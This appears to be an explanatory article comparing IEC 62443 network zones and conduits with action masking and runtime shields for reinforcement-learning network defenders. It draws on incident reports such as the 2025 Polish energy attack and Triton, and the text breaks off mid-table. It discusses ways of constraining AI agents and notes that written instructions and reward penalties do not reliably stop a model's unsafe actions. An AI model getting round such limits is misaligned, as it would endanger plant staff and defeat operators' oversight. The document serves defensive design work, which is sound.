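# Industrial network zones as a model for limiting what AI agents can do: IEC 62443 segmentation and action masking compared

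## What do zones, conduits and action masks restrict, and why compare them?

IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, which are the computers, controllers, sensors and networks that run a physical process such as refining oil or propelling a ship. Its best-known idea is segmentation, in which engineers divide a plant's equipment into groups called zones and let the zones exchange data only over a few controlled links called conduits. Action masking is a machine learning method in which a program removes some of a learning agent's options before the agent picks one. Both methods limit in advance what a component can do, without relying on it to behave well. The resemblance has begun to matter in practice because researchers now train agents to defend industrial networks, where a wrong action can stop a pump or leave an operator without a working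 screen.

### A small plant

An industrial control system is built around control loops. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes a loop in which a sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target and calculates a correction, and an actuator, such as a valve or motor, makes the correction. Some loops repeat every few milliseconds. Operators watch the process and change the targets on screens.

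A hypothetical small plant heats a cleaning liquid in a tank and pumps it into drums. Its office network carries email, orders and accounts. Its operations network has two operator screens, an engineering workstation where staff reprogram the controllers, and a historian (a server that stores measurements). Two controllers sit below these, a tank controller for the heater and a pump controller for the pumps. A separate safety system has its own temperature sensor and its own switch, and it cuts power to the heater if the tank gets too hot, whatever the tank controller is doing.

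Plants like this once had no link to the outside. They ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware, and according to NIST, they are now exposed largely because they later adopted ordinary computers and networks and allowed remote access. Managers want production figures, so someone connects the historian to the office network. If nothing divides the network, an attacker who tricks a clerk into opening an attachment can move from the clerk's laptop to the engineering workstation, rewrite the heater's program, and then look for the safety system.

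### Zones and conduits

A zone is a group of assets that share security requirements and sit behind a common boundary. The two controllers in the example form one zone because both need an immediate response to every message, and the owner wants their programs changed only during planned maintenance. The safety system has stricter requirements, so it belongs in a different zone even if it is in the same cabinet. Zones can therefore be logical as well as physical, and *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) includes both in its definition.

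A conduit is a group of communication channels that have common security requirements and connect two or more zones. This definition is close to the one in ISA (2020), the American edition of the standard's part on zones, where a channel is a single link between assets. In the plant, the historian copies temperatures and drum counts to the office over a conduit. The owner could put a firewall on it, or a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction. With a diode, office staff can read yesterday's output, but nobody in the office can send a command back over that link. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency and four other departments and agencies, describes such outward flow as the usual pattern in industrial segmentation.

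Conduits are easy to undercount. ISAGCA's *How to Define Zones and Conduits*, an article from an industry alliance that promotes the standard, gives a serial cable between two computers as an example of a conduit and notes that one controller can easily connect to ten or more. A line on a diagram doesn't stop anything until someone turns it into rules. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which derives network rules from threat analyses, distinguishes the security functions that engineers assign to a zone from the per-identity rules that a conduit enforces. The standard has its own procedure for deciding where the lines go, based on risk assessment.

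Segmentation limits how far the damage from an incident spreads, which CISA calls the "blast radius." An attacker may still take over the clerk's laptop, but if the boundary holds, they can't use it to change the heater's program.

### Agents that learn to defend a network

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and reward. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation (the state) and picks one option from a list (the action). It then receives a number (the reward) and the next state. No one supplies the right answer. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over a run. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action based on what the agent observes. In most current work, a neural network computes those probabilities. For example, given an alert on the engineering workstation, a trained policy might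 assign 0.9 to disconnecting the machine, 0.08 to waiting, and the remaining 0.02 to all other actions combined.

An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so developers train it in a simulator rather than in a working plant.

A learned defender is an agent trained in this way to respond to attacks on a network. Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, trained one on a simulation of a ship's control system, covering propulsion and chilled water. At each step, the defender either waits or picks a device to contain (cut off so that the infection cannot spread), eradicate (clear of malicious software) or recover (bring back into service). A run lasts at most 50 steps. It ends with a positive reward once every infection is gone, or a negative reward if the attacker takes all the critical devices.

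The defender in this simulation sees unreliable alerts. In the hardest setting, an infected device has a 75% chance of raising an alert at each step, a clean device has a 3% chance of raising a false one, and a quarter of the defender's actions fail.

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes a system closer to the example plant, with an office subnet, a supervisory subnet, controllers and two water tanks. The defender has seven possible actions: keep watching, reset one of three supervisory computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything at once. A reset removes the attacker but can also interrupt production. The model penalizes the defender for its actions, but the paper says it does not yet consider operational safety as a constraint on the strategy. The policy can therefore learn from the penalties to avoid some resets,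 but nothing in the model forbids a reset at a dangerous moment.

### What an action mask removes

An action mask lists which actions an agent may choose at each step. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) defines it as a value of 1 or 0 for every pair of a state and an action. Where the value is 0, the software sets the action's probability to zero before the agent chooses, and the probabilities of the remaining actions add up to 1. Programmers use masks partly because a neural network has a fixed number of outputs, so they cannot remove unavailable actions from one step to the next and have to mask them instead.

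Most action masks are validity masks, which remove impossible or pointless actions. *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (2025) uses them to limit a defender to the actions available in the current state. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) recommends the practice because it matches operational reality and makes learning more efficient. In a typical rule, used by Wilson and colleagues, the mask removes "contain" for any device that is already contained.

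A permission mask removes actions that are possible, and perhaps useful, because somebody has decided to forbid them. Examples are scarcer than for masks that exclude invalid actions. Wilson and colleagues had already cited a traffic-signal controller whose designers used masking for safety when Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, masks had so far served only to exclude invalid actions. Stappert and colleagues masked actions that a business could take, in one illustration any order of more than twice the previous period's demand. But they did so to get a better or more trusted policy, which is different from enforcing a prohibition even when breaking it would score better.

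One way to tell the two kinds of mask apart is to consider what would happen without the mask. If choosing a masked action would only waste a step, the mask is a validity mask. If the action would go ahead and the heater would lose its controller in the middle of a batch, it is a permission mask. The rules for a permission mask need more care because a gap in them can damage equipment, whereas a gap in a validity mask mostly wastes training time.

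Masks also differ in whether they change. A static mask is the same in every state. A state-dependent mask is computed afresh from the observed state of the system, and so depends on the observation being right. The two distinctions cut across each other, and a learned defender in the example plant could need all four combinations:

| Mask | Action removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Static validity mask | Eradicate on the tank's temperature sensor | The sensor runs no software that malware could infect |
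| State-dependent validity mask | Contain on an operator screen that is already cut off | The action would change nothing |
| Static permission mask | Any action on the safety system | The owner never lets the defender touch it |
| State-dependent permission mask | Contain on the tank controller while the heater is on | Operators would lose sight of a hot tank |

Some real rules are hard to classify. Wilson and colleagues also remove "contain" and "eradicate" for any device that shows no alert. They present this as a mask on invalid actions, and with perfect alerts it would be one. But in their hardest setting, where a quarter of infected devices show no alert at a given step, the rule sometimes removes the correct action. It is perhaps better understood as a policy that the defender may not disturb a machine without evidence, which is sensible in many plants.

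### The shared idea and the first difference

Segmentation and action masks both assume that a component may choose badly and that the limit must hold anyway. The firewall between the office and operations networks blocks a command to the heater whether it came from malware or a careless engineer. A mask gives a forbidden action probability zero, however highly the neural network rated it. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that operate laboratory instruments. It argues that written instructions to a model are not an enforceable boundary, because the model may misinterpret them, and that a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system restricts the agent regardless of which script or tool is running.

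Punishing bad actions during training, the obvious alternative, works only if the agent continues to avoid them afterwards. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) rejects this method as a safety measure for industrial plants: "a reward shaped to discourage unsafe actions is not a circuit that prevents them."

Segmentation limits which components can communicate, while a mask limits which choices one agent can make. For example, the plant's defender might run on a server in the operations network while malware on the engineering workstation sends the tank controller a new program. The defender's mask would not stop this, because it limits only the defender's own choices. A firewall between the workstation and the controllers could block the message.

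Conversely, an action mask can block a command that a conduit allows. Operators have to send temperature targets to the tank controller, so the conduit between them must carry those messages. If its firewall filters only by address and protocol, it lets through a target of 160 °C as well as one of 60 °C. If an agent sets the targets, a mask can remove the 160 °C option but keep the 60 °C one.

Industrial practice offers finer controls than the simple firewall in this example. CISA counts permissions to read or write individual data points inside a controller as a form of segmentation. IEC 62443 has seven foundational requirements, and *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* places zones and conduits under one of them, restricted data flow. Another, use control, covers what an authenticated user or program may do once it has access. A permission mask arguably has more in common with use control than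 with zones.

### Why the comparison is worth making

No published work appears to compare zones and masks in detail. Ghanem's work comes closest, since it uses both. It simulates a factory with 74 devices, divided into zones and conduits according to IEC 62443, in which a learned defender adjusts the security settings. A runtime check separate from the defender's policy, called a shield, examines each proposed action and replaces any that breaks a hard constraint with a safe fallback. The defender can tighten a conduit, and so alter the boundaries that protect the plant, but the shield blocks changes to segmentation during an emergency unless someone has approved them beforehand.

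In the experiment, attackers reached the physical process in 24.7% of simulated attacks against the plant's existing static controls and in 3.3% against the learned defender. All the strategies tested obeyed the same hard constraints, so the improvement reflects how the defender adapted within those limits. The experiment was not designed to measure how much the limits themselves help.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) places enforcement points between AI agents and the resources they use, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) maps an agent's tools onto the system calls and programs of an ordinary computer. Neither of these related papers compares industrial zones with action masks. That comparison has to draw on separate literatures by control engineers and machine-learning researchers.

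Industrial engineers have worked with this kind of limit for longer than designers of learned defenders. According to ISAGCA, the committee behind the standard introduced zones and conduits long before the standard's first versions appeared in 2007. Wilson and colleagues leave masks based on safety-critical criteria to future work. Designers of learned defenders therefore have much more practice at removing pointless moves than at forbidding harmful ones, which is the problem that zones were meant to solve for machines. Some of the industrial method may carry over directly, such as setting limits according to the damage a component could do. Other parts may not, because a rule about who can send messages to whom does not limit what a permitted message will do to a hot tank. The question is which parts carry over to an agent's choices, and why.

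## How does IEC 62443 decide what each component may reach?

IEC 62443 gives a plant's owner a procedure for grouping machines into zones according to the harm an attack on them could do, and a catalog of protections to choose from according to each zone's risk. It does not list which machines may communicate with each other. What a component may reach depends on its zone, the conduits that lead out of that zone, and the messages those conduits allow. ISA introduces the procedure with a warning that there is no simple recipe for securing a control system, because every system presents a different risk and every owner tolerates a different amount. Two companies with identical plants could therefore both follow the standard and draw different zone boundaries.

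### From ISA-99 to IEC 62443

The International Society of Automation (ISA) formed the ISA99 committee in 2002 to write security standards for control systems, according to instrumentation.co.za's *ISA99 committee advances cybersecurity standards* (2015). *IEC 62443* (2015), a short history by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, dates the committee's first document, on concepts and terminology, to 2007. In 2010 ISA renumbered the series to match the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the international edition. INCIBE argues that zones (groups of machines) and conduits (the paths between them) are practical because it is usually easier to protect a few known paths than to secure every machine.

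Four parts of IEC 62443 help determine what a component may reach. Part 1-1, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2009), defines the terms and models. Part 3-2, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), gives the procedure for drawing zones and deciding how much protection each one needs. Part 3-3, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), lists the capabilities a whole control system must have to provide that protection. Part 4-2, published in 2019, does the same for single products such as a controller or a network switch. All four are still in their first editions, though IEC corrected part 3-3 in 2014 and part 4-2 in 2022.

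Eric Cosman, co-chair of the committee, writes in ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Status of the 62443 Standards* that second editions of parts 3-2, 3-3 and 4-2 are in preparation. A separate European amendment would adapt part 4-2 to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The amendment's comment period closed in June 2026, and IEC's catalog entry for part 4-2, *Security for industrial automation and control systems*, lists publication for August 2027.

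IEC sells the standard, and the 31-page part 3-2 costs 260 Swiss francs. The free previews contain the scope, the definitions and the names of the requirements, but public accounts of the requirements themselves are mostly paraphrases. These can blur the difference between "shall," which marks an obligation, and "should," which marks a recommendation.

### Drawing the zones

Part 3-2 has seven groups of requirements, numbered ZCR 1 to ZCR 7 (for "zone and conduit requirement"). Under ZCR 1, the owner defines the system under consideration by fixing its perimeter and finding every point of access. *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021), a guide to the procedure from the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, recommends including everything from the field sensors to the equipment that the control and office networks share, and any cloud service that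 performs a control function. In the small plant that heats cleaning liquid, this includes the historian and its link to the office. If the pump supplier once left a cellular modem in a cabinet and nobody lists it, none of the later steps will cover it.

ZCR 2 is an initial risk assessment. The guide defines risk as consequence multiplied by likelihood, and at this stage the assessors set the likelihood to one. They assume that an attack succeeds with no safeguards in place and ask how bad the result would be. The guide reproduces a sample severity scale that rates a death, an outage of more than seven days at one site, or a loss of more than $500 million as high, and a recordable injury or an outage of less than a day as low. By this measure, the historian is not a serious concern, but the tank's heater is, because an overheated tank could kill someone.

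Setting the likelihood to one is crude, but it keeps the first sketch of the zones from depending on guesses about attackers. Consequences are also better known than likelihoods. Plants with hazardous processes already study what happens when a heater or valve goes wrong, and a tank boils over the same way whether a hacker or a broken sensor causes it.

In ZCR 3, the owner partitions the system. Assets can go together because they are equally critical, perform the same function, stand in the same place, need the same access or belong to the same department. The guide allows an owner to draw the zones directly from the standard's separation rules, or to refine them with the results of the initial assessment. There are five such rules:

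| What to separate | Case in the small plant | Force of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control systems from business systems | The controllers and the office network | Mandatory |
| Safety-related assets from other control assets | The temperature cutout and the tank controller | Expected, with a fallback: a zone that mixes them counts as safety-related throughout |
| Temporarily connected devices from permanent ones | A technician's laptop | Recommended |
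| Wireless devices from wired ones | A tablet that operators carry around | Recommended |
| Devices that connect through outside networks | The pump supplier's remote-support computer | Recommended |

An owner who uses the fallback for safety systems, leaving the temperature cutout and the tank controller in one zone, has to protect both to the standard the cutout requires. This may well cost more than separating them.

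The standard recommends separate zones for devices that can carry threats past a boundary, such as a technician's laptop that may have recently been on a hotel network. It makes an exception for a handheld device that never leaves one zone and has no outside connection. Wireless devices get their own zone because walls and locked doors don't contain radio signals. The access point that links them to the wired network then becomes a conduit, where the owner can put a firewall.

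ZCR 4 requires comparing the initial risk with the risk the owner will tolerate. If the initial risk is already tolerable, the owner may skip the detailed assessment and go straight to documenting the requirements. According to the guide, this is unlikely unless the consequences are so slight that the plant wouldn't need safety systems.

### Assessing each zone in detail

Assessors carry out the detailed assessment, ZCR 5, for every zone and conduit. It has thirteen steps, which ISA lists in order in the contents of part 3-2. The assessors identify threats and vulnerabilities, estimate the consequences and likelihood of an attack without protection, and combine these estimates into an "unmitigated" risk. They then set the zone's target security level. If the unmitigated risk is more than the owner tolerates, they take existing protections into account and estimate the likelihood and impact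 again to find the remaining risk. If that is still too high, they look for more protections. Finally, they document the result.

Suppose the owner of the small plant scores consequence and likelihood from 1 to 3 each, multiplies the two scores, and tolerates a result of up to 3. The threat is that someone gets into the engineering workstation and rewrites the heater's program.

1. A worker could die, so the consequence is 3. The workstation shares a network with a historian that the office can reach, so the likelihood is also 3, and the unmitigated risk is 9.
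2. A firewall already stands between the office and the historian. The assessors lower the likelihood to 2, which leaves a risk of 6.
3. The owner fits the tank controller with a key switch that blocks new programs unless somebody turns it by hand. The likelihood falls to 1 and the risk to 3, which is tolerable.

Another remedy is to move an asset into a better protected zone, so the owner may have to redraw the zones after the assessment. The owner can also accept the remaining risk or transfer it, for instance to an insurer.

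The scores in this example are invented, and a real owner's scores can be uncertain too. The standard's annex contains sample risk matrices of several sizes, but the owner chooses the scale and the tolerable risk. Likelihood is especially hard to estimate because it depends on whether someone with the necessary skill and resources wants to attack this plant. The guide warns that ignoring the uncertainty can lead to "misleading and potentially dangerous decisions." A team that wants to avoid buying a key switch can probably find reasons to give a likelihood score of 1.

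The order of the steps helps prevent this. The assessors set the target level before they count existing protections, so a zone doesn't get a lower target just because it already has a firewall.

Under ZCR 6, the owner writes the results into a requirements specification. It contains a drawing that assigns every asset to a zone or conduit, the characteristics of each zone and conduit, the assumed threats and operating conditions, and the level of risk the owner tolerates. An engineer who later wants to connect a new device can check whether those assumptions still hold.

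ZCR 7 requires approval from the managers responsible for the process. Outside consultants often lead these assessments with help from the plant's own experts, but neither group usually has the authority to accept a risk of someone's death on the company's behalf, so the procedure leaves that decision to the managers. When ISASecure, a certification program, evaluates a working plant, its evaluators first review how the owner assessed the risk, because the zones and target levels follow from that assessment.

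### Security levels

A target security level describes the kind of attacker a zone should be able to withstand. The most recent wording of the scale is in CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), the draft of the European amendment to part 4-2:

- Level 1 reduces the risk of casual or accidental misuse.
- Level 2 reduces the risk of misuse by people with simple means, few resources, general skills and little motivation.
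- Level 3 is for people with sophisticated means, moderate resources, moderate motivation and skills specific to control systems.
- Level 4 is for people with similar skills and means, but extended resources and high motivation.

There is also an implicit level 0, which carries no requirements.

Security levels are easy to confuse with safety integrity levels, which engineers use for equipment such as the heater's cutout. ISA Interchange, ISA's blog, explains that a safety integrity level is a band of failure probabilities, while a security level is a set of qualitative requirements. A cutout at safety integrity level 2 should fail no more than once in every hundred times the plant needs it. A zone meets security level 2 by having a certain list of protections, and how often those protections stop an attack has to be measured separately.

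The standard uses the same scale for three kinds of security level. The target level (SL-T) is what the risk assessment calls for in a zone or conduit. The capability level (SL-C) is what a product or system can provide if the owner sets it up properly. Of the three, part 4-2 defines only this one, since a manufacturer can't know where a controller will be installed. The achieved level (SL-A) is what the installed system actually provides. A firewall with a capability level of 3 has a much lower achieved level if a technician has left in a rule that allows all traffic.

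A single number is often too blunt, so an owner can set a separate level for each of the standard's seven foundational requirements. In order, they cover who a user is (identification and authentication), what that user may do (use control), whether anyone has tampered with the system (system integrity), who can read its data (data confidentiality), where data may travel (restricted data flow), how quickly staff react to a security event (timely response), and whether the system keeps running (resource availability). The target then becomes a vector with seven entries. The safety zone in the small plant might have this one:

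SL-T = (2, 3, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3)

Confidentiality gets a 1 because it hardly matters if a stranger learns the tank's temperature, while restricted data flow gets a 3 because it matters a great deal if a stranger can send the cutout a message. To check a system against the target, an engineer compares the vectors entry by entry. A system with capability (3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3) exceeds the target in three places but still falls short, because its 2 for restricted data flow is below the required 3, and a higher score for confidentiality doesn't make up for that. The owner would have to add what the standard calls a compensating countermeasure, such as a separate firewall, outside the system.

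### What a level demands at the boundary

Each entry in the vector corresponds to a list of requirements in part 3-3, and the list grows with the level. For restricted data flow, two requirements do most of the work. One covers how the owner divides the network, and the other covers what happens to traffic at the boundary of a zone. In paraphrase, the additions at each level are:

| Level | Dividing the network | Protecting the boundary |
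|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate control networks from other networks, and critical control networks from the rest, at least logically | Monitor and control the traffic that crosses |
| 2 | Make these separations physical | Deny all traffic by default and allow exceptions |
| 3 | Run network services without depending on outside networks | Be able to cut all outside communication ("island mode"), and block all traffic if the boundary device fails ("fail close") |
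| 4 | Isolate critical control networks both logically and physically | Nothing further |

A logical separation can be a setting in a shared switch that keeps two groups of machines apart. A physical separation gives each group its own switches and cables, which costs more, but a mistake in one configuration file can't undo the separation.

Under deny by default, the firewall passes only the messages on a list and drops everything else. For the conduit between the historian and the office, the list might contain a single entry that lets the historian send its hourly figures to one server. The firewall blocks unfamiliar traffic from a new attack or a new device, even if nobody anticipated it. At level 1, the standard requires only that the boundary control traffic, so a firewall that allows everything except a few known dangers could arguably comply. The standard therefore lets a zone's components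 reach far less by default at level 2 than at level 1.

Island mode lets an engineer deliberately disconnect the operations network. If the owner learns that malware is spreading through the office, the engineer can cut the link while the plant keeps making cleaning liquid. This works only if the plant doesn't depend on outside services, so level 3 also requires independent network services. If the controllers get their clock signal from a server in the office, cutting the link may also stop the pumps.

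A firewall that crashes or loses power can either let all traffic through or block it all. From security level 3 upward, IEC 62443 requires it to block all traffic automatically, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the firewall's rules by crashing it.

The same group includes two smaller requirements. A control system must block personal messages from outside, such as email and social media, so the attachment that fooled the clerk cannot reach the operations network directly. It must also support partitioning its applications by how critical they are, so safety functions, control loops and engineering tools need not share a computer or an operating system.

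None of these rules limits what happens inside a zone. If the tank controller and pump controller share a zone, the boundary doesn't stop them from sending each other commands. It also doesn't further check messages it has allowed in from outside. Use control, the foundational requirement for what an authenticated user may do, covers both cases. CENELEC's draft counts people, software processes and devices as users, so use control would already apply to an AI agent with an account on the system. The basic rule in part 3-3 is to check each operation against the user's permissions, divide duties, and give users only the privileges their jobs need. Level 3 also lets a supervisor override those permissions for a limited time. Level 4 adds approval by two people for actions that could seriously affect the process.

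### Essential functions and failing closed

A security measure can cause the damage it is meant to prevent, so IEC warns in the introduction to part 3-3 against any protection that could stop a plant's essential functions from working. These functions include a safety shutdown and the operators' ability to see and control the process. INCIBE likewise reads part 3-3 to mean that performance and availability must not suffer when an owner implements its requirements.

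The rule changes several measures that are routine in an office. Most systems lock an account after repeated wrong passwords. A panicking operator could trigger that lock in an emergency, and an attacker could trigger it on purpose, so part 3-3 exempts workstations where people have to respond at once. Automatic screen locks have a similar exception. Virus scans and software updates must not slow down more important processes. CENELEC repeats in its draft that authentication must not prevent local emergency actions, so the red button beside the tank works without a password.

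A learned defender's "contain" action is a security measure too, and the same rule would apply to it.

The rule conflicts most directly with failing closed. Suppose a firewall between the operator screens and the tank controller loses power. If it fails closed, no attacker can get through, but the operators can't see the temperature of a hot tank. Part 3-3 partly addresses this by adding the condition that a boundary that fails closed should not disrupt the safety system or other safety-related functions. The small plant meets this condition because the cutout's sensor, logic and switch are all in the safety zone. The cutout needs no message from outside that zone, so it still works if every firewall fails.

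The operators' view is harder to protect. The owner could move the screens into the controllers' zone, but then malware on a screen could reach the heater without crossing a firewall. A second firewall could take over when the first fails, though it may have the same flaw. A thermometer and a manual switch on the tank would let someone take control by hand, but only if someone is there. The standard doesn't specify which option to use. A boundary can safely fail closed only where nothing essential has to cross it, which is a reason to settle what is essential before drawing the zones.

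Deny by default causes a similar problem that takes longer to appear. If an engineer leaves a rarely used alarm off the list of permitted messages, the firewall will block it the first time it matters. Testing can reveal the omission only if it covers the rare conditions that set off the alarm.

### A refinery's safety zone

Suppose the owner of an oil refinery has divided it into zones in this way. One zone holds the safety system for the hydrocracker, a unit that uses hydrogen at high pressure to break heavy oil into lighter products. The owner's definition of this zone forbids all writes from outside, allows certain reads, and names who approves changes.

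A read retrieves a value from a device, such as the current pressure, while a write changes a value. On a safety controller, that value could be the pressure at which the controller shuts the unit down. An attacker who raised this limit would disable the protection without causing any immediate sign of trouble. The definition therefore lets outsiders read values, which are useful to operators every day, but blocks writes because they could remove the last safeguard.

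A simple firewall can't enforce this distinction between reading and writing. In Modbus, a common industrial protocol, reads and writes go to the same address over the same kind of connection, and a code inside the message tells them apart. Code 3 reads stored values, and code 6 writes one. The firewall has to look inside each message to check the code. For a manufacturer's private protocol, the firewall's makers must know how the protocol works.

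Reads also carry some risk, because a read request is a message that enters the safety zone and the controller has to process it. A malformed request might crash the controller, and a flood of valid ones might slow it down. A data diode that lets traffic only out of the zone would remove this risk, but the safety system would then have to send its readings without receiving a request, which older equipment may not be able to do.

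The ban applies to every sender outside the zone, including a refinery engineer who wants to correct a setting from their desk, and it stays the same in every state of the process. This makes it simpler than a rule that depends on whether a particular write is safe. As a limit on an agent's choices, it would be a static permission mask.

Staff still need a way to make legitimate changes. One solution is to keep an engineering workstation permanently inside the safety zone, although the ban would not stop malware on it from making writes. A technician's laptop is harder to accommodate. If the owner follows the recommendation to give temporary devices their own zone, the laptop is outside the safety zone, so the definition forbids its writes. Someone must then grant an exception or move the work to a machine inside the safety zone.

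For this reason, the name of the approver matters as much as the technical rule. Over the life of a refinery, a supplier will ask for remote access to the safety controller, or a project team will ask for one small write to save a trip across the site. Each request may be sensible on its own, and the firewall will enforce any rule an administrator enters. Under the definition, these requests go to a person with the authority to refuse them.

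## How well have industrial network boundaries held in practice?

A zone like the refinery's limits a component regardless of how the component behaves, but only if the owner knows every path into the zone, the device at each boundary works, and the traffic it lets through is harmless. Real attacks have exploited failures of all three conditions. Investigators write reports about boundaries that failed and seldom about attacks that a firewall stopped, so these reports are better evidence of how boundaries fail than of how often they do.

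### Paths the owner didn't know about

In May 2011, Sean McGurk of the U.S. Department of Homeland Security told a U.S. House hearing that in hundreds of security assessments at private companies, assessors had never found an operations network separate from the company's office network. They found 11 direct connections between the two on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases. McGurk gave these figures in a spoken answer and didn't explain how the assessors chose the companies or counted the connections. The figures predate the parts of IEC 62443 that cover defining zones and protecting their boundaries.

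More recent figures count companies with weak boundaries rather than connections. Dragos, which sells industrial security software and services, found poor separation between office and operations networks in 81% of its service reports (*OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines*). In 2025, 49% of the reports had elevated findings about remote access, and 53% identified internet-facing systems. Companies that hire Dragos aren't a random sample, and "poor separation" may range from a missing firewall to a few loose rules. In a survey by the SANS Institute (2025), which trains security staff, 31% of respondents had no central inventory of their remote access points. Owners without one will struggle with the first step of the zoning procedure, finding every point of access.

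In December 2025, an attacker used an overlooked network path to stop part of a Polish heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by CERT Polska, one of the country's national response teams, reconstructs the route. The plant had a controller with a built-in cellular modem, which exchanged data with the regional grid operator over a private mobile network. A wind farm that the attacker had already broken into used the same network, and a misconfiguration let any device on it connect to any other. The attacker went from the wind farm to the plant's controller, which still had its default password, and then to the control systems.

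The plant also had a firewall, which the attacker tried and failed to log in to twice, three days apart. These attempts came from inside the network the firewall was supposed to protect, so blocking them made little difference. On December 29 the attacker shut down the steam turbine and the water treatment system. The operators recovered quickly enough that no customer lost heat or electricity. The plant initially blamed a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance at the time. CERT Polska's analysis took more than three months.

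The grid operator had restricted its link to the wind farm by requiring all communication with the farm's control equipment to use a serial connection and an industrial protocol, and the wind farm complied. But nobody had set requirements for the administration page of the cellular router that carried this traffic, and the router had a second port that led to the wind farm's own network. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack through a private mobile network, but found that the same misconfiguration is common in Poland. It advises plants to treat such a network like the internet if they don't control its configuration and can't verify its security.

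Malware can also get past a firewall on a USB drive that someone carries into the plant. Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, reached control computers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection. It could spread on USB drives, and it altered the programs in the controllers that ran the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. CISA warns that removable media are a significant way into industrial systems because so many of those systems are isolated, and staff still have to move files in and out.

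Shared hardware can also undermine a boundary. Many companies run several virtual machines on one physical server, and Dragos' *Launched* (2026) reports that ransomware groups target the software that manages them. When attackers encrypt that software, operators can no longer see or control the process, even though the physical equipment still works. Two zones separated by a firewall can still fail together if they run on the same server.

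### Boundary devices under an attacker's control

The attacker also damaged equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms on the day of the heat and power plant attack. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), each affected site used a single device as both its firewall and its remote-access gateway. The device's login page was open to the internet and required only a password. CERT Polska couldn't establish how the attacker entered each device, but some had been vulnerable for long periods, and companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites.

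Many of these sites had divided their networks into subnets, but this did not help because the attacker had administrator rights on the device that kept the subnets apart. CERT Polska thinks the attacker probably used those rights to obtain the password of an account that could already reach every subnet. Without such an account, the attacker could have changed the device's rules. The standard's requirement that a boundary device fail closed would not have helped either, because the device hadn't crashed.

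The attacker damaged the equipment that connects the farms to grid operators, who lost remote control of the sites. The turbines and solar panels kept generating power. CERT Polska warns that the attacker had enough access to disrupt generation too, although losing all 30 sites would not have destabilized the Polish grid.

A boundary can also fail without an attacker. CISA (2025) and the US Coast Guard searched the network of an unnamed critical infrastructure organization for intruders and found none, but they did find that misconfigured restrictions let someone with an ordinary user account connect from an office workstation to a machine on the control network. The organization had designated several computers as secure gateways to its control systems, but these lacked the extra protection and monitoring that gateways need.

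An engineer who read only the organization's network plans might have missed all of this. For this reason, IEC 62443 separates a zone's target security level from its achieved level. Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443* explains that owners generally determine the achieved level after the system is in operation. The next change to a firewall rule can make that result out of date.

### Triton and the key switch

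In 2017, attackers placed malware on an industrial plant's safety system. The malware, known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan, targeted Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, the attackers moved through the plant's office and operations networks to reach the safety system.

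According to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government advisory, the malware needed unrestricted access to the safety network, and it needed the physical key switch on the front of the controller to be in the "program" position. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that Dragos's analysis of the attack found both conditions at the plant. Someone had left the key in program mode, and the safety system was on the operations network, against best practice.

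Andrew Kling of Schneider Electric gave much the same account in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* and blamed "a series of missteps" by the customer. Schneider Electric had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Dragos's finding about the key supports it. The two accounts differ on how the safety system was exposed. Kling said it was connected to a buffer network at the level of the office systems. In both accounts, the safety system had a network path that it should not have had.

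The attack was discovered because the safety controllers detected a fault and shut the process down. The attackers' mistake may have prevented a worse outcome at the plant.

The small plant's owner relied on a similar switch to lower a risk score from 6 to 3. If a technician leaves the key in the wrong position after maintenance, the score returns to 6. The risk assessment on file still lists it as 3, and the heater works as usual, so nobody has a reason to check the key. An alarm that sounds whenever the controller is in program mode would help, provided that operators don't get used to it.

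### Harmful messages over a permitted link

A firewall can work as intended and still let an attack through, because its rules allow traffic from an attacker who logs in with an engineer's password. In 73% of all incidents Dragos has responded to, attackers had compromised credentials for a remote-access connection or a gateway computer.

Filtering by protocol leaves a similar opening, because a rule that admits a protocol often admits both reads and writes, as with the refinery's Modbus messages. At the Polish heat and power plant, the attacker connected to three Siemens controllers using the protocol Siemens designed for them. Staff later found the controllers stopped and locked with a password. Older controllers often cannot check who sent a command, since most industrial networks run without authentication or encryption, according to CISA.

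Looking inside each message, a method called deep packet inspection, narrows this opening. How much a firewall can block depends on how much it examines, as these examples from the small plant show:

| What the firewall examines | What it can block on the way to the tank controller |
|---|---|
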